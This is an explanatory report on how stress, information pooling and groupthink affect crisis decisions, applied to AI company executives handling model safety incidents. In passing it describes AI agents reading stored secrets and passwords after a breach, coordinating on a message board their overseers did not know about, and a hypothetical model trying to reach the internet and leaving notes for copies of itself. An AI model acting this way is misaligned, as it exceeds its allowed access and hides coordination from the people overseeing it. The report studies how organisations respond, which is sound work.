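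In *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972), Holsti compared the leaders of 1914 with ExComm, President Kennedy's advisers in the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans also felt short of time, but they tried to gain more, compared several options and considered how to leave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time and a way out. Holsti's evidence for 1962 was much thinner because most of the secret record was still closed. He relied largely on public statements and participants' recollections, which tend to flatter a group that succeeded. *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter, 2003) compared newspapers from both crises. In 1914, reports increasingly exaggerated the other side's interest in power and played down their own side's. The newspapers of 1962 showed a contrasting pattern.

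The difference could have other causes besides stress. Some of the time pressure in 1914 was real, and the generals had created it years earlier. Russia had no plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone. When the Kaiser asked to attack only in the east, the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that an army of a million men could not be improvised. Even a perfectly calm ruler would have had few options ready, because others needed to be prepared before the crisis.

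Other crises went better than 1914. Detailed studies of several international crises found that the quality of decisions often held up or improved. George describes an upside-down U, in which moderate stress improves performance and severe stress impairs it. But the curve is hard to apply, because its peak differs between people and tasks, and historians can seldom tell from documents whether a leader's stress was moderate or severe.

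### When control does not move to the top

Many historians of international crises have found that a crisis centralises decisions, partly because they usually write about presidents, monarchs and their closest advisers. Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin challenged this "centralisation thesis" in a 1993 essay reprinted in Boin (2008), *Crisis Management*. They distinguished leaders, who set the general course, from people on the spot, and described seven patterns besides centralisation. Authority may pass downwards informally or under a prior plan, or departments may fight over it. Leaders may freeze, insist that the problem belongs to somebody else, or decide not to act. Events may also force people on the spot to act without permission.

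After an explosion aboard Apollo 13 in 1970, flight managers on the ground at first wanted to continue to the Moon. The astronauts had felt the jolt and understood the damage better, and the managers gradually gave them a larger part in bringing the craft home. At the Heysel football stadium in Brussels in 1985, by contrast, where 39 people died, police officers saw fighting between fans escalate for about 25 minutes. Their orders were vague, they could not reach their section's commander, and the chain of command did not let them contact anyone higher.

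't Hart and colleagues proposed that the pattern depends mostly on how much time people think they have and whether the organisation ran on strict hierarchy or flexible project teams before the crisis.

| Perceived time pressure | Strict hierarchy | Flexible organisation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Leaders centralise further, while people on the spot freeze | Leaders delegate informally or avoid responsibility, while people on the spot act on their own |
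| Low | Leaders centralise and departments compete, while staff follow existing plans | Leaders delegate formally and departments bargain, while staff respond in varied ways |

These patterns are hypotheses, and the authors chose cases to illustrate them, so the cases cannot show how common each pattern is. But the cases refute the claim that control always moves upwards, and they make the laboratory results less puzzling. Driskell and Salas suggested that a leader might listen to everyone in a small team but rely on a few trusted people in a large organisation. An executive could do both on the same day, consulting freely inside a meeting while cutting off everyone outside it.

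The Hugging Face incident fits the flexible column better than the centralisation thesis. On-call staff and security responders seem to have made most of the urgent choices before leadership learned of the link to Hugging Face, though executives may have done more than OpenAI's timeline shows.

### Several days without enough sleep

After the July alert, OpenAI took ten days to shut down the last version of the model. A crisis that long leaves people tired as well as frightened, and fatigue and fear have some of the same effects.

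In a 2010 meta-analysis, Julian Lim and David Dinges combined 147 cognitive tests from 70 articles on people who had gone up to 48 hours without sleep. Lapses of attention worsened by about 0.78 standard deviations, a large effect. Accuracy in reasoning fell by only about 0.13 standard deviations, which could have been chance. This seems reassuring for executives, whose job is to reason rather than monitor a screen.

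But most tests of reasoning supply all the facts and do not change halfway through. In 1999, Yvonne Harrison and James Horne gave ten people a marketing game in which conditions kept changing, once with normal sleep and once during 36 hours awake. After 32 hours without sleep, the players kept repeating decisions that had stopped working and struggled to recognize that the situation had changed. Their scores on a separate test of critical reasoning did not fall. Ten people is a small sample, but the pattern is worrying, because a tired executive might still argue fluently for a plan that no longer fits the facts. Staal's review includes a similar finding, that fatigue worsened complex decisions but not simple ones.

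People also adapt less well to short nights than they think. In a 2003 study of 48 adults, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues allowed some of them only four or six hours in bed for 14 nights. By the end, these groups had deficits in attention and memory as large as those after one or two nights without sleep. Yet their ratings of their own sleepiness rose only slightly after the first few days. Executives who say they feel fine on the sixth day of a crisis may therefore be poor judges of whether they should still be making decisions.

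### What to expect from AI executives

Nobody has tested threat rigidity on AI executives, so any prediction about them is inferred from research on students, naval trainees and governments. The most plausible prediction is that a decision group facing a new kind of model behaviour will treat it as a familiar problem, such as a software fault or an ordinary break-in. OpenAI's responders did much the same on 5 July, when they repaired a breached service and the tests resumed. That does not confirm the thesis, because their leaders had never heard of the agents' message board, and calm people can make the same mistake when they lack information.

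According to the thesis, whether a group becomes too cautious or too bold depends on which response is familiar. Pressure would favour going ahead at a company used to fixing problems and releasing the product on time, but if a company has recently halted its tests, as Anthropic did in July, stopping may come more easily the next time.

Rival launches add to the pressure because they make a delay feel like a loss. Anthropic cited less careful competitors when it dropped its implied commitment to pause. If executives see the competitor as the main threat, they may focus on the launch date and give less attention to evidence about the model. Executives who fear leaks and press stories like those about Meta's incident and the German wiki also have a reason to tell fewer people, and they may leave out the researcher who understands the behaviour. The group would then have less information and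 tighter control even if nobody in it felt stressed.

Leaders really are short of time when an incident moves at machine speed. OpenAI's agents were reading stored secrets less than three hours after the July alert, which is hardly enough time to gather a board. But executives can also mistake a deadline they set themselves for one they cannot move, much as the governments of 1914 became trapped by their own timetables. Executives can postpone a planned launch, but staff need to cut off an agent with working passwords at once. After that, the group usually has more time to think.

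## Why groups fail to use what their members know

Extra time helps a decision group only if its members share what they know. A company puts specialists in the group because each knows things the others don't. Yet experiments since the 1980s have found that groups use this kind of knowledge badly, even when nobody is frightened, tired or hiding anything.

### The hidden-profile experiment

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. The researchers wrote 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, the researchers divided the facts among the members. In one version, each member read all of A's bad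 points but only two of A's good points, a different two for each person, and all of B's good points but only one of B's bad points. Together, the four members still had every fact, and the researchers had told them that others in the group might know things they did not. The students handed back the descriptions, discussed the candidates and chose one.

When every member had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best option, A, compared with 18% when the facts were divided among members. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile, because members can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

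Discussion didn't correct members' first impressions. In the version described above, support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after it. In 47 of the experiment's 56 groups, one candidate began with the most supporters, and the group chose that candidate in 43 of the 47. Seven groups with divided facts chose A, but each happened to include at least two people who had preferred A from the start.

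### Three executives and ten facts

Suppose three executives have to decide whether to continue a training run. Between them they know ten facts.

| Who knows | Facts | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| All three | The run is on schedule; the model passed its last safety test; a rival launches next month; stopping would cost two weeks | Continuing |
| Head of research only | The model has tried to reach the internet; it has left notes for other copies of itself | Stopping |
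| Head of security only | A monitor was off for two nights; someone has used a test password from outside | Stopping |
| Head of legal only | A supplier has complained of strange traffic; a contractor cannot confirm that the test machines are offline | Stopping |

If every fact counts equally, each executive sees four reasons to continue and two to stop, and reasonably prefers to continue. Together, however, they know four reasons to continue and six to stop. If the three vote without first sharing what they know, they will unanimously make the wrong choice and will probably find their agreement reassuring.

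An executive has to hear at least three of the four private facts that the other two hold before knowing more reasons to stop than to continue. For all three to change their minds, the group has to share at least five of the six private facts.

Real facts don't count equally. The outside use of a test password might be enough on its own to justify stopping, but then the decision depends on whether one person mentions it.

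### Why private facts stay private

Part of the problem is probability. If each executive has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a private fact has a 40% chance of coming up. A fact that all three know has a 78% chance, because any of them can raise it. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) found a similar gap in an experiment with groups of three, whose members mentioned 79% of the shared facts and 55% of the unshared ones. If each of the executives' six private facts independently had a 55% chance of coming up, at least five would do so in only about 16% of meetings.

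Groups also repeat shared facts more often than unshared ones once someone has raised them. This repetition takes up time without helping much. Winquist and Larson found in *Information pooling* (1998) that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected the quality of a group's decision.

Members also defend the option they preferred beforehand. They tend to treat the discussion as a debate and offer facts that support their side, so a head of legal who wants to continue may leave out the supplier's complaint. Even sharing every fact doesn't solve this. In a study of people deciding alone, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) found that most of those who started with a misleading set of facts still missed the best option after they received the rest. They had judged the new facts by how well these fitted their first preference. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*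 (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) cites other researchers' calculation that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even if members shared every fact.

Groups make worse decisions when members state their preferences early. Nicholson and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt in which 40% of groups found the best answer when they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they exchanged preferences first. A chief executive who opens a meeting by asking who wants to continue may therefore make a good decision much less likely.

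Finally, people trust a fact more when somebody else can confirm it. Everyone in the example can vouch for the rival's launch date, but only the head of security can vouch for the monitor. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged shared information more credible and more important for this reason. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests that group members also seem more capable to each other when they mention things everyone knows. Leaders and recognised experts have less need to impress, and they raise more unshared facts than other members do. A junior researcher called in to brief the executives may be the only person in the room who has read the model's logs, but has more need to impress than they do.

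### How large the effect is

In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups mentioned more shared than unshared information, by about two standard deviations, a very large gap by the standards of psychology. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarises another of their results: groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. If that figure is a ratio of odds, as is usual in such analyses, about a third of hidden-profile groups would solve a problem that 80% of fully informed groups solve.

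Lu and colleagues also compared two measures of how well a group pools its facts. Decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with the share of all available private facts that came out, but only 0.25 with the share of the discussion that members spent on private facts. This suggests that a chair should worry more about which private facts nobody has mentioned yet than about how long the group dwells on one. The correlations don't prove that pooling caused the better decisions, since more capable groups may both share more and choose better.

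Groups that meet online have the same problem. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three people did a hiring task by online chat. Without help, groups revealed an average of 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate, and 33% of groups chose that candidate unanimously. With an AI facilitator that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and raised alternatives, 57% did. The facilitator did not have the right answer, so it must have helped by changing how people talked. But an AI company in a safety crisis might hesitate to use a facilitator closely related to the model under discussion.

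Professionals have the same difficulty as students. In 1996 James Larson and colleagues asked teams of three medical staff (a resident, an intern and a student) to diagnose two fictional patients. Each member first watched a different version of an interview with the patient. Some symptoms appeared in every version and others in only one. The teams were more likely to discuss the symptoms all members had seen, and brought them up earlier.

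The residents, who led the teams, repeated more of the information than the other members did, and they repeated unshared facts at a growing rate as the discussion went on. This can keep a fact in the discussion after a junior member has mentioned it once. But a leader can only repeat what somebody has already said. The residents were also the most experienced people present, so it is hard to tell whether their position or their knowledge explains their behavior.

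### When members start out disagreeing

Stasser and Titus expected groups to share more information if their members began with different preferences. To create that disagreement, they gave members conflicting facts, but only 12% of those groups chose the best candidate, compared with 24% of groups in which every member's facts favoured the same wrong candidate.

In a better test, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates, one of whom was clearly the best given all the facts. Each student read a misleading selection of them and stated a preference, and the researchers used these preferences to form groups of three.

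| Group | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed and nobody was right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had read all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Unsurprisingly, a group does better when a member already has the right answer. But disagreement also helped when everyone was wrong. Members who disagreed had to give reasons, and this brought out more facts about the candidate none of them had chosen. Having three preferences in the group rather than two made no difference to the success rate. One of the groups whose members agreed mentioned no facts at all and stopped once they had told each other that they preferred the same person.

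The result for groups with one member who was right is a little less certain, because the researchers could not assign people to be right. Those who reached the right answer despite misleading facts may have been better at the task in other ways.

The groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed. The extra 11 minutes are a minor delay when a company has a day to decide, but a serious one when an agent is reading stored passwords. All of the disagreement was sincere, and someone told by the chair to disagree may not have the same effect.

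### From students to executives

The main reason to doubt that these experiments apply to companies is that researchers arrange the shared facts to mislead the group. If the private facts favor the same option as the shared ones, a group that discusses only what everybody knows will still choose well. Nobody has measured how often executives face a real hidden profile.

In a safety crisis, leaders seem likely to miss information that only a few people have. Every executive knows the launch date, the cost of delay and what competitors are doing, while signs of trouble tend to appear in logs that only specialists read. If everyone has seen an alarming test result but only one engineer knows that the test was faulty, failing to share that knowledge would also lead the company to stop for no good reason.

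Unlike the students, executives can also ask for more data. They can phone the engineer, read the logs or pause the run while someone checks. This is a real advantage, but people have to suspect that something is missing before they ask for it, and a group that agrees from the start has little reason to suspect that.

Knowing that the evidence is incomplete does not necessarily help either. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, gave groups of students a murder mystery. Of the groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve it, 67% named the right suspect, compared with 35% of those that believed they did not. Believing that the evidence is insufficient may encourage people to treat the question as a matter of opinion. A group deciding whether a model might have reached a capability threshold usually believes this about its own evidence.

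Executives who already know each other should be better than strangers at using what each of them knows. *Group composition and decision making* (Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale) found that groups of acquaintances were better than groups of strangers at identifying the right suspect when each member held different clues. Strangers did better when everyone had the same clues. Most hidden-profile experiments use strangers, so they may exaggerate how badly an established executive team would do.

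Most of the students had no reason to hide anything, and a shared reward for the right answer does not seem to be enough to make groups use what their members know. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best option, and their groups still found it less often than they would have by guessing. Toma and Butera, in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, found that members who were competing with each other held back more of their private facts than members who were cooperating. The competing members were also more reluctant to give up their first preferences, which was the main reason their decisions were worse.

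Executives both cooperate and compete. In the example, the head of security might not want to admit that the monitor was off, and the head of research may have promised the chief executive that the run would finish on time. Anyone whose job or shares depend on the launch has a reason to think an awkward fact can be raised later. Executives also differ in power. A subordinate who has just heard the chief executive argue for continuing takes a risk by giving a reason to stop.

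### When the rules forbid sharing

People in these experiments were free to say anything they knew, but employees of a company may not be. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI used "information tenting", under which staff could discuss a sensitive project only with colleagues cleared for it. Security teams also have reasons to limit who knows about a flaw they have not yet fixed, and companies can lose the legal protection for a lawyer's advice if they circulate it too widely.

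The best evidence on what such rules do comes from ordinary computer break-ins. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers handling a breach often kept outside investigators from talking directly to the client's staff and strictly limited who inside the company could see the conclusions, in order to keep the findings out of later lawsuits. As a result, the people who had to repair the system could know less about the break-in than the lawyers did.

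At least three groups in an AI company could be separated in this way. Alignment researchers know how a model behaves, security staff know what it has accessed, and lawyers know who has complained and what the company must report. The American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 found a similar division among intelligence agencies, which each held clues to the plot. Córdova and colleagues quote its conclusion that the biggest obstacle to connecting the clues was "human or systemic resistance to sharing information".

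Secrecy also makes a warning less persuasive. If the head of legal can say only that there are confidential reasons to stop, the other two cannot check that opinion, though they can check the four facts on the other side. They will probably give the opinion less weight than they would give the confidential facts behind it.

These rules matter because a leaked flaw or a stolen model could do serious harm, but a company can keep them and still pool what its staff know. It could clear one person to see the files of all three teams and require that person to brief the decision group. Better discussion alone would not be enough, because the person who knows the missing fact may not be in the room. This happened in July 2026, when the leaders handling OpenAI's breach had never heard of the agents' message board.

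## Groupthink: the theory and the tests of it

Members of a group may also know what is wrong with a plan and keep it to themselves. In early 1961 the historian Arthur Schlesinger, then an adviser to President Kennedy, wrote a memorandum objecting strongly to a CIA plan to land an army of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. But in the White House meetings about the plan, he only asked a few timid questions. Kennedy approved the invasion, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated the roughly 1,400 exiles within three days.

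In *Groupthink*, the American psychologist Irving Janis asked how such able advisers could have accepted such a poor plan. He concluded that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. He developed the idea in a 1972 book and revised it in 1982.

### Janis's model

In groupthink theory, certain conditions make group members seek agreement, which produces eight symptoms. These symptoms lead to defects in how the group decides, and the defects make failure more likely.

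Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, traces how Janis's list of conditions for groupthink grew. In 1972 Janis named four: the group is cohesive, it is cut off from outside opinion, its leader promotes a favourite solution, and it has no methodical procedure for deciding. After studying the Watergate cover-up, he added similar backgrounds and beliefs among members, and high stress from an outside threat. The 1982 version also included temporarily low self-esteem, for example after a recent failure. Cohesion mattered most; Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, note that Janis considered it necessary for groupthink but not sufficient.

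Janis thought that group members seek agreement because it relieves stress. People who share responsibility for a frightening decision reassure each other that the plan is sound and that they are decent people for choosing it. He found most of the symptoms of groupthink in the decision to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs.

| Symptom | Janis's evidence |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Kennedy's advisers believed they could hide the American role, even after news of the plan began to leak |
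| Shared rationalisation | His example comes from Vietnam: when asked what would happen if six weeks of bombing failed, officials answered that four more would do |
| Belief in the group's morality | Senator William Fulbright presented his misgivings, and Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions |
| Stereotypes of opponents | The advisers assumed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force in a surprise attack |
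| Pressure on dissenters | Kennedy let the CIA rebut each doubt at once, and skipped Schlesinger when he asked members to vote |
| Self-censorship | Schlesinger put his objections in writing but held them back in meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Members took silence for consent, while Kennedy and two of his most senior advisers held different assumptions about the plan |
| Mindguards (members who shield the group from unwelcome information) | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger to stop objecting, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials |

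A group with these symptoms considers few options and does not think through what it wants to achieve. It seeks little outside information and favours information that supports its plan. It doesn't reconsider the options it rejected or the risks of the one it chose, and it makes no plans in case that option fails.

Janis suggested nine remedies, many of them taken from two successes, the Marshall Plan and Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis:

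- Ask every member to act as a critic, and accept criticism of the leader.
- Do not let leaders state a preference when they hand the group a problem.
- Have separate groups work on the same question under different leaders.
- Ask members to discuss the question with trusted colleagues in their own departments and report back.
- Invite outside experts to challenge the group.
- Have at least one member argue against the majority at each meeting.
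- Spend time on rivals' warning signals and on different explanations of what they intend.
- Split into subgroups with different chairs, then compare conclusions.
- After a provisional decision, hold a "second-chance" meeting for remaining doubts.

He admitted that open debate may take too long in an emergency and that outside groups make leaks more likely. Rules like OpenAI's "information tenting" would also make it difficult to ask colleagues for their views.

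### The Bay of Pigs in later records

In 1998 Roderick Kramer, an organisational psychologist at Stanford, re-examined the decisions on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, using declassified documents, oral histories and new memoirs that had not been available to Janis. Kramer found less evidence that advisers were trying to keep their group together. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson had judged their options mainly by the political consequences, and above all wanted to avoid losses that would damage their reputations. During the 1960 campaign, for instance, Kennedy had attacked the previous administration for being weak on Cuba. If he had cancelled an invasion it had started planning, his opponents could easily have attacked him for it.

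Some of Janis's own evidence fits this account at least as well as it fits his. Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger that the president had made up his mind and that everyone should now help him. An adviser who goes quiet after hearing this has probably concluded that arguing is useless, rather than come to agree with the group. Esser describes a 1989 study in which Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's cases and concluded that advisers on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam had gone along in public without being persuaded.

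The difference affects which remedy is likely to work. A second-chance meeting might help people who have talked each other into a bad plan, but it would do little for a leader who understands the plan's risks and is more worried about the consequences of cancelling it. Both accounts can apply to the same decision, since a president can have political motives while some of his advisers sincerely believe the plan will work.

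### Leaders who push a solution

Matie Flowers ran one of the first laboratory tests of groupthink in 1977. Teams of undergraduates played school administrators who had to decide what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Each member had some information that the others lacked. Flowers trained some leaders to press for their own solution and for unanimity, and others to encourage discussion. Teams whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts.

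Carrie Leana found a similar result in 1985 when she had student teams recommend the order in which a company should lay off six employees. Teams with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions, and when the leader announced a preference early, they tended to adopt it. Yet members of these teams agreed less with the leader's solution in private. A chief executive who opens a meeting by stating a preference and hears no objections has therefore learned little about what the others think.

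Aldag and Fuller objected that this finding is partly true by definition, because a group whose leader discourages it from exploring alternatives will explore fewer of them. They are right about the number of solutions, but it was less obvious that members would also mention fewer facts or disagree in private. A more serious gap is that Flowers did not measure the quality of the decisions. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, concluded that the early experiments on leadership and cohesion had not shown worse decisions. The hidden-profile studies help fill this gap, because groups tended to decide better when members shared more of the facts that only they knew.

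Aldag and Fuller also complained that researchers had tested groupthink only on students. They seem to have missed Kyle's unpublished 1980 thesis, *Groupthink in decision making*. Kyle put 192 government and corporate staff into groups of four to work on immigration policy and capital punishment, and varied leadership style, cohesion and stress. The results did not support the theory as a whole, but leadership style had the largest effect on both the atmosphere and the quality of decision-making.

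Archival evidence supports the same conclusion. Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, analysed 19 Cold War crises that Janis and two colleagues had earlier coded for errors in handling information. Errors were more common where groups lacked traditions of impartial leadership and methodical procedure. They were no more common where members had similar backgrounds or the group had recently failed, though Janis had expected both to matter.

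The evidence from companies fits the theory less closely. In *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams*, Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998) studied the top teams of seven Fortune 500 companies, each during a period of success and a period of failure. Failing teams roughly resembled Janis's picture of groupthink, and successful ones his picture of careful deliberation. But the successful teams also took risks, were cohesive and had strong, opinionated leaders, while some failing teams argued until they split into factions.

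These results are compatible if a leader can hold strong opinions without closing the discussion. Aldag and Fuller make a similar distinction between a leader who insists on a good procedure and one who promotes a particular outcome. Kennedy's handling of the Bay of Pigs shows how hard it can be for leaders to tell whether they are closing the discussion. According to Janis, Kennedy probably asked more sceptical questions about the plan than anyone else, but he let its sponsors answer every one and rarely asked whether others shared his doubts.

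### Cohesion

Tests have mostly failed to support the claim that cohesion contributes to groupthink. Flowers found no difference between teams of friends and teams of strangers. Leana found that students who had not worked together before held back more information than students who had. In 1994 Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. They did find a hint of harm in large groups whose cohesion came from members liking each other rather than from commitment to the task.

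In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested the theory on ten political decisions made by real governments. They coded how historians and other writers had described each group by sorting a fixed set of statements about group behaviour according to how well each statement fitted the account. They then compared the results with the pattern that groupthink should produce. Their results matched Janis's classification of all seven of his original cases. They also classified Britain's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink, but not President Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, which Janis had suspected was an example. Agreement-seeking was strongly linked to faults in the group's structure and procedures, but not to cohesion or a stressful situation.

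This is the most careful archival test of the theory, but its results depend on the views of the writers whose books it coded. Most of them knew how the decision had turned out, and a writer explaining a disaster may look harder for conformity. Historical cases are also poorly suited to detecting an effect of cohesion. McCauley noted that all the groups he re-examined, including those that decided well, were cohesive and under threat.

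Defenders of the theory reply that most experiments created the wrong kind of cohesion. Friends may like each other without thinking of themselves as a group that has a reputation to protect. In 1992 Marlene Turner and colleagues built cohesion in some groups by having members discuss what they had in common and wear group labels. They also warned some groups that a video of their discussion would be shown in training classes if they did badly. Cohesive groups under this threat made poor decisions, as Janis would predict, but so did loosely connected groups under no threat. In a later experiment, threatened groups did better if they had a distraction to blame for a bad result. This suggests that the desire to protect the group's image is partly responsible for poor decisions. These results come from one experimental programme, however, and don't establish cohesion as the main cause in every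 case.

Parts of Janis's theory are also in tension. He expected members of a cohesive group to feel more accepted and so less afraid to speak, which fits Leana's result, but he also listed self-censorship as a symptom of groupthink, which contradicts it. Schlesinger's silence also looks deliberate, whereas Janis thought groupthink works mainly by making people sincerely believe in the plan.

### Whether the symptoms belong together

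If groupthink is a single condition, groups with one symptom should usually have the others. Choi and Kim (1999) tested this in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations* by asking 108 employees of five large corporations about six of the eight symptoms. The employees belonged to 30 teams, each of which had been through a crisis in the past year. Their answers about the six symptoms were barely related, scoring 0.25 on a scale where 1 means that all the questions measure the same thing and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

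The symptoms of groupthink instead formed two clusters. The first was pressure on dissenters, rationalisation and self-censorship. Teams that reported more of these also reported a worse decision process (a correlation of 0.44), but they did not perform significantly worse. The second was feeling invulnerable, moral and unanimous. Teams that reported more of these feelings also reported a better decision process and better results (a correlation of 0.47 with performance).

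The study does not establish that feeling invulnerable helps in a crisis. The employees rated their own teams after the event, and people whose team succeeded may remember it as more confident and united than it was. The questions were also milder than Janis's terms. One asked whether members had been confident of producing good solutions, but that confidence was not really an illusion if they then produced them. The study does undermine treating high morale as a warning sign, and silenced objections are a better one.

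### The critics and the replies

Aldag and Fuller objected mainly that no study had tested the whole model or produced results entirely consistent with it. They also argued that Janis had mostly studied disasters, which cannot show whether the same behaviour is common in successes. They thought he had treated group members as passive victims of pressure, when people in organisations often agree for their own purposes. They may want to keep the leader's favour, repay an ally or save their influence for another argument.

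Esser answered that groupthink resembles a medical syndrome, in which a patient need not have every symptom. A group without a rival, for example, could suffer from groupthink without stereotyping anyone. He also thought the theory had been tested too few times to justify abandoning it. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen tests in 25 years.

This defence makes the theory harder to test. Janis wrote in 1989 that practically all the symptoms had to be present, along with the conditions and the defects. Turner and Pratkanis found no published support for that strict version, or for a weaker one in which more conditions produce more groupthink. The remaining claim is that different combinations of conditions have different effects. That is probably true, but it makes few predictions that could turn out to be wrong, because almost any group that agreed on something and later regretted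 it would qualify as a case of groupthink.

In 2005 the psychologist Robert Baron accepted that groups suppress dissent, become overconfident and move towards extreme positions, but argued that they do so routinely, even in ordinary meetings. He suggested that this requires much less than Janis supposed. Members need only identify with the group, see a group norm and have some doubt about their own judgement. If Baron is right, companies need to worry about conformity before an emergency. But the symptoms would then explain little about why one group's decision failed and another's succeeded, because both groups probably had them.

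### Applying what is left to AI companies

The best-supported finding, on leaders who state their preference first, applies directly to AI companies. OpenAI's rules give the chief executive the final decision, and founders still run several leading companies. Their colleagues have good reasons to respect their judgement. If such a leader opens a crisis meeting by saying the launch should go ahead, the experiments suggest the others will offer fewer options and facts, and some will agree without meaning it.

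A shared mission is a less certain danger, because it is a form of cohesion, and cohesion alone does not predict bad decisions. It could still do harm by keeping out or driving away people who would have started with a different view. In the hidden-profile experiments, groups did worst when all their members preferred the same wrong option. One OpenAI employee's impression, shared in an online discussion, was that many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join the company, and that most of those who left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. The same employee also described a workforce that had roughly doubled every year and split into subcultures, which is nearly the opposite of Janis's close-knit group. A handful of executives could still be much more alike than their staff.

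People at an AI company may also believe that their rivals are less careful. Anthropic relied on this argument when it dropped its implied commitment to pause. The belief fits two of Janis's symptoms, stereotyping outsiders and believing in the group's own morality, but it may be correct. In an earlier study, from 1979, Tetlock analysed public statements by leaders in Janis's cases. Leaders in the groupthink cases praised their own side more than the other leaders did, but did not criticise their opponents more. This suggests that a group's praise of itself deserves more suspicion than its criticism of rivals, so a decision group might check its claim to be careful at least as closely as its claim that the others are reckless.

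Owning shares in the company gives people a reason to agree that has nothing to do with group loyalty. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the equity was worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI then said it had never taken back vested equity and would not do so, and it released former employees from the promise. The agreements covered departing employees, not executives in a meeting, but they show how much money a critic could have at stake. This pressure fits Aldag and Fuller's account better than Janis's, and appointing a devil's advocate would not remove it.

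There is good evidence that AI researchers disagree openly. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time. His account suggests that he raised his objections and lost the argument. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an opinion piece by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that researchers hold more power than their chief executives because they are scarce. It notes that they have opposed military contracts, asked regulators to investigate their own employer and, in 2023, helped bring back a dismissed chief executive by threatening to leave.

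That last example is ambiguous, since a workforce that rallies behind its leader within days might be showing independence or conformity. Staff power of this kind is also slow, because open letters and resignations take days or weeks. The piece concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release. A researcher who resigns in protest also can't argue against the decision in later meetings.

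Groupthink does not explain much of what is known about the Hugging Face incident. The leaders who handled the breach in July lacked a crucial fact, and OpenAI's timeline does not mention anyone suppressing doubts. But the timeline does not cover what was said in meetings. To find out whether participants kept doubts to themselves, an investigator would have to ask each of them privately what they had thought at the time, before knowledge of the outcome changed their memories.

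## What the records of nuclear standoffs show

The Cuban missile crisis began after an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba on 14 October 1962. The missiles were within range of American cities. Tapes cover many of ExComm's meetings during the crisis, so historians can compare what participants later remembered with what they said at the time. USIP, a peace institute founded by the US Congress, counts 43 hours of tape and considers the crisis the best-documented example of how a president makes vital decisions about national security.

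Welch and Blight, in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, value the tapes for their candour, since nobody in the room knew about the recorder except Kennedy and possibly his brother Robert, the attorney general. But the advisers also met at the State Department and in the president's private rooms, where there was no recorder. Historians depend on written notes for those meetings, including the one on 20 October that settled the American response. The sociologist David Gibson (2022), in *Minutes of History*, compared recordings of four White House meetings with officials' notes of them and found that note-takers could leave out evidence of disagreement.

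### From an air strike to a blockade

On 16 October, Kennedy favoured bombing the missile sites. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, wanted a larger attack. They would rather have done nothing than bomb only the missiles, according to University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) summarises the objections to bombing that accumulated over the next few days: a strike would miss some of the missiles, kill many Soviet soldiers and leave no room for diplomacy. Kennedy also feared for West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. On 19 October he told the Chiefs that attacking Cuba would give the Soviet Union "a clear line to take Berlin", History News Network reports.

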